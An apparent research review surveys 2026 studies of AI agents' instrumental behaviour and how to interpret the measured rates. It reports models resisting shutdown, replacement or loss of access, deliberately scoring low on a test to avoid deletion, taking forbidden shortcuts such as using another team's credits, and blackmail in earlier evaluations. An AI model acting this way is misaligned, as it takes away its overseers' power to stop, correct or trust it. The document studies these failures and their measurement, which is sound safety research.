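*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closest to including the right control. It uses seven workplace tasks, such as preventing a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service, or finishing an analysis before its machine goes out of service. Each task has an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or keeping the machine running. Each task also has eight versions, and ten models did each version three times. They took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%).

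Two of the versions permit the shortcut, but it helps with the task in only one of them. Models took it in about 8% of runs when it helped and about 0.5% when it didn't. This difference is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that models reason from the assigned goal. Imitation doesn't easily explain it, and neither do misread instructions, because the permission was the same in both versions. The forbidden cases lack the same control, because no version has a shortcut that is both forbidden and useless.

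Blocking the approved procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Telling the model that the task was critical, or adding a threat to its existence, made almost no difference. This supports the worry about Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, where the model also had no acceptable way to reach its goal.

The results vary widely between goals and between models. Three of the seven tasks account for 85% of the shortcuts, and two Gemini models account for 66%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Because the researchers built every task around a helpful shortcut, the benchmark can't show how often ordinary tasks contain one. In terms of Thorstad's three claims, it measures how often models pursue a subgoal whose usefulness is assumed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that evidence about particular tasks doesn't establish convergence across final goals.

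### Routine work and requests to stop

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models on ten system administration tasks, ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 runs. An automated judge looked for access, resources or persistence beyond what the task required, and flagged 51 runs (1.8%). Human reviewers confirmed 40 of them. Warning the model that it would be terminated if it failed too many tests didn't raise the rate, which was 1.0% with the warning alone and 2.0% without it. Some of the flagged behaviour was confusion, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro started tasks it hadn't been assigned yet.

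The judge flagged all 40 runs in which the prompt explicitly told a model to seek power, so it doesn't miss blatant cases. But the low overall rate depends partly on what counts as power-seeking. While working, the models received a security alert telling them to abandon their task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues record these responses separately from power-seeking, but someone mainly interested in shutdown might well include them.

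Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, address such doubts by letting the model check whether a request really comes from its operator. They inserted shutdown requests into 150 randomly chosen pieces of work: 50 software repairs, 50 command-line tasks and 50 recorded sessions of real developers. Seven models each received six kinds of request at ten points in every piece of work, for 63,000 tests in total. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the software repairs, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% in the developer sessions.

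Non-compliance rose sharply when the models had no way to check the request. On the command-line tasks, it rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23.0% for Claude Fable 5. Caution about unverified requests can be reasonable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones planted in the files it was reading, while Fable 5 stopped for one.

Doubts about the sender don't explain all the failures, because some models carried on after confirming that the request was genuine. In 12% to 26% of the failures, depending on the set of tasks, the model's stated reason was that the task took priority.

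This is the closest any of these studies comes to sampling ordinary goals. It has no planned control, but one of the six requests works as a rough one. That request included the information that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes, so continuing would achieve nothing. Non-compliance was lowest for this request in all three sets of work. In the developer sessions it was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. This is more consistent with an agent that continues because somebody wants the work than with a fixed habit of finishing, although the wording of the requests also differed. The tests cover only whether a model stops when asked, not whether it would gather resources or take steps in advance to avoid being stopped.

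### Decisions about the agent itself

The newest results are much less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues ran fifteen models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or pass its work to a replacement. The agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of episodes. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Resistance was most common, at 69%, in decisions about giving up access or computing power.

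The definition is broad enough to include objecting before complying, and handing the decision back to the person, which accounts for 43% of the cases for Claude Haiku 5.5. Many people would call that good behaviour. But the wanted outcome did not happen in 70% of all cases, so most were more than polite objections.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote pairs of scenarios that pose the same decision but change who suffers the consequences. Agents deliberately did badly on a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.

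In other pairs, the agent's own survival mattered less than the work or the people who depended on it. A coding agent resisted uninstalling itself in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when its memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. When a cost cut threatened an ordinary tool, agents resisted in 64% of episodes, compared with 51% when it threatened the agent. Without that comparison, a reader could easily mistake the 51% for self-preservation.

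Different changes also affected different stated reasons. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, it cited its own fate in 3% of episodes, down from 10%, but still cited the task in 12%. Stated reasons can be wrong, but this pattern suggests at least two mechanisms, and only the one about the task looks much like reasoning from an assigned goal. The pairs vary who is affected but not whether the agent's survival would help with its task, so they can't settle whether concern for its own fate is itself instrumental.

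### Why these scenarios are not a sample of goals

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 possible scenarios, and researchers search until they find one of the ten. If the model misbehaves in that scenario 95% of the time, they can truthfully report a rate of 95%, even though the rate across all 1,000 scenarios is below 1%. The search is worth doing because it shows that the failure is possible and gives developers something to fix, but it doesn't measure how common the failure is.

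In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, their follow-up to the blackmail study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say that they deliberately looked for failures and often tailored the details of scenarios to the models they were testing at the time. They ran each scenario 20 times per model and warn against using the failure rates to rank models, since a low rate may mean only that they hadn't found the version of the scenario that would make that model fail.

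Adding scenarios doesn't make a test more representative if they all describe similar situations. Zhang and colleagues identify eight pressures towards self-preservation, such as the threat of permanent deletion and the absence of anyone reviewing the agent's actions, and at least seven of the eight are high in each of their 142 scenarios. People who use AI agents for scheduling or bookkeeping rarely create such a situation. Biyani and colleagues sampled tasks at random, but from collections of programming and command-line work, which cover a narrow range of what people want done.

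Using ordinary tasks also biases the results, because most take minutes or hours and, as with Gallow's milk delivery, more computing power or a longer life would contribute little to them. Low rates on such tasks are good evidence about the goals people assign today, but weaker evidence about long projects, where the same model would benefit more from resources and lose more if interrupted.

### What a low rate after safety training means

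The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the 2025 blackmail evaluation, meaning that none of them blackmailed anyone in its scenarios. This is progress, but it doesn't show what models with unselected goals would do, because Anthropic changed its training to remove the behaviour after observing it.

If 30% of goals would lead a model without safety training to resist shutdown, and safety training prevents 95% of those cases, we would observe resistance at a rate of 1.5%. We would observe the same rate if safety training did nothing and only 1.5% of goals led to resistance in the first place. Omohundro claimed that the drives will appear unless somebody counteracts them, and these models have been trained against them. The low rate by itself therefore neither supports nor refutes his claim.

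How developers reduce misbehaviour also affects how well the improvement extends to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations much like those in the tests, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the reasons for refusing reduced it to about 3%. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas achieved the same improvement with far less data, and that model also did better on a broader set of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included situations resembling the blackmail test, had a misbehaviour rate close to zero on that test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.
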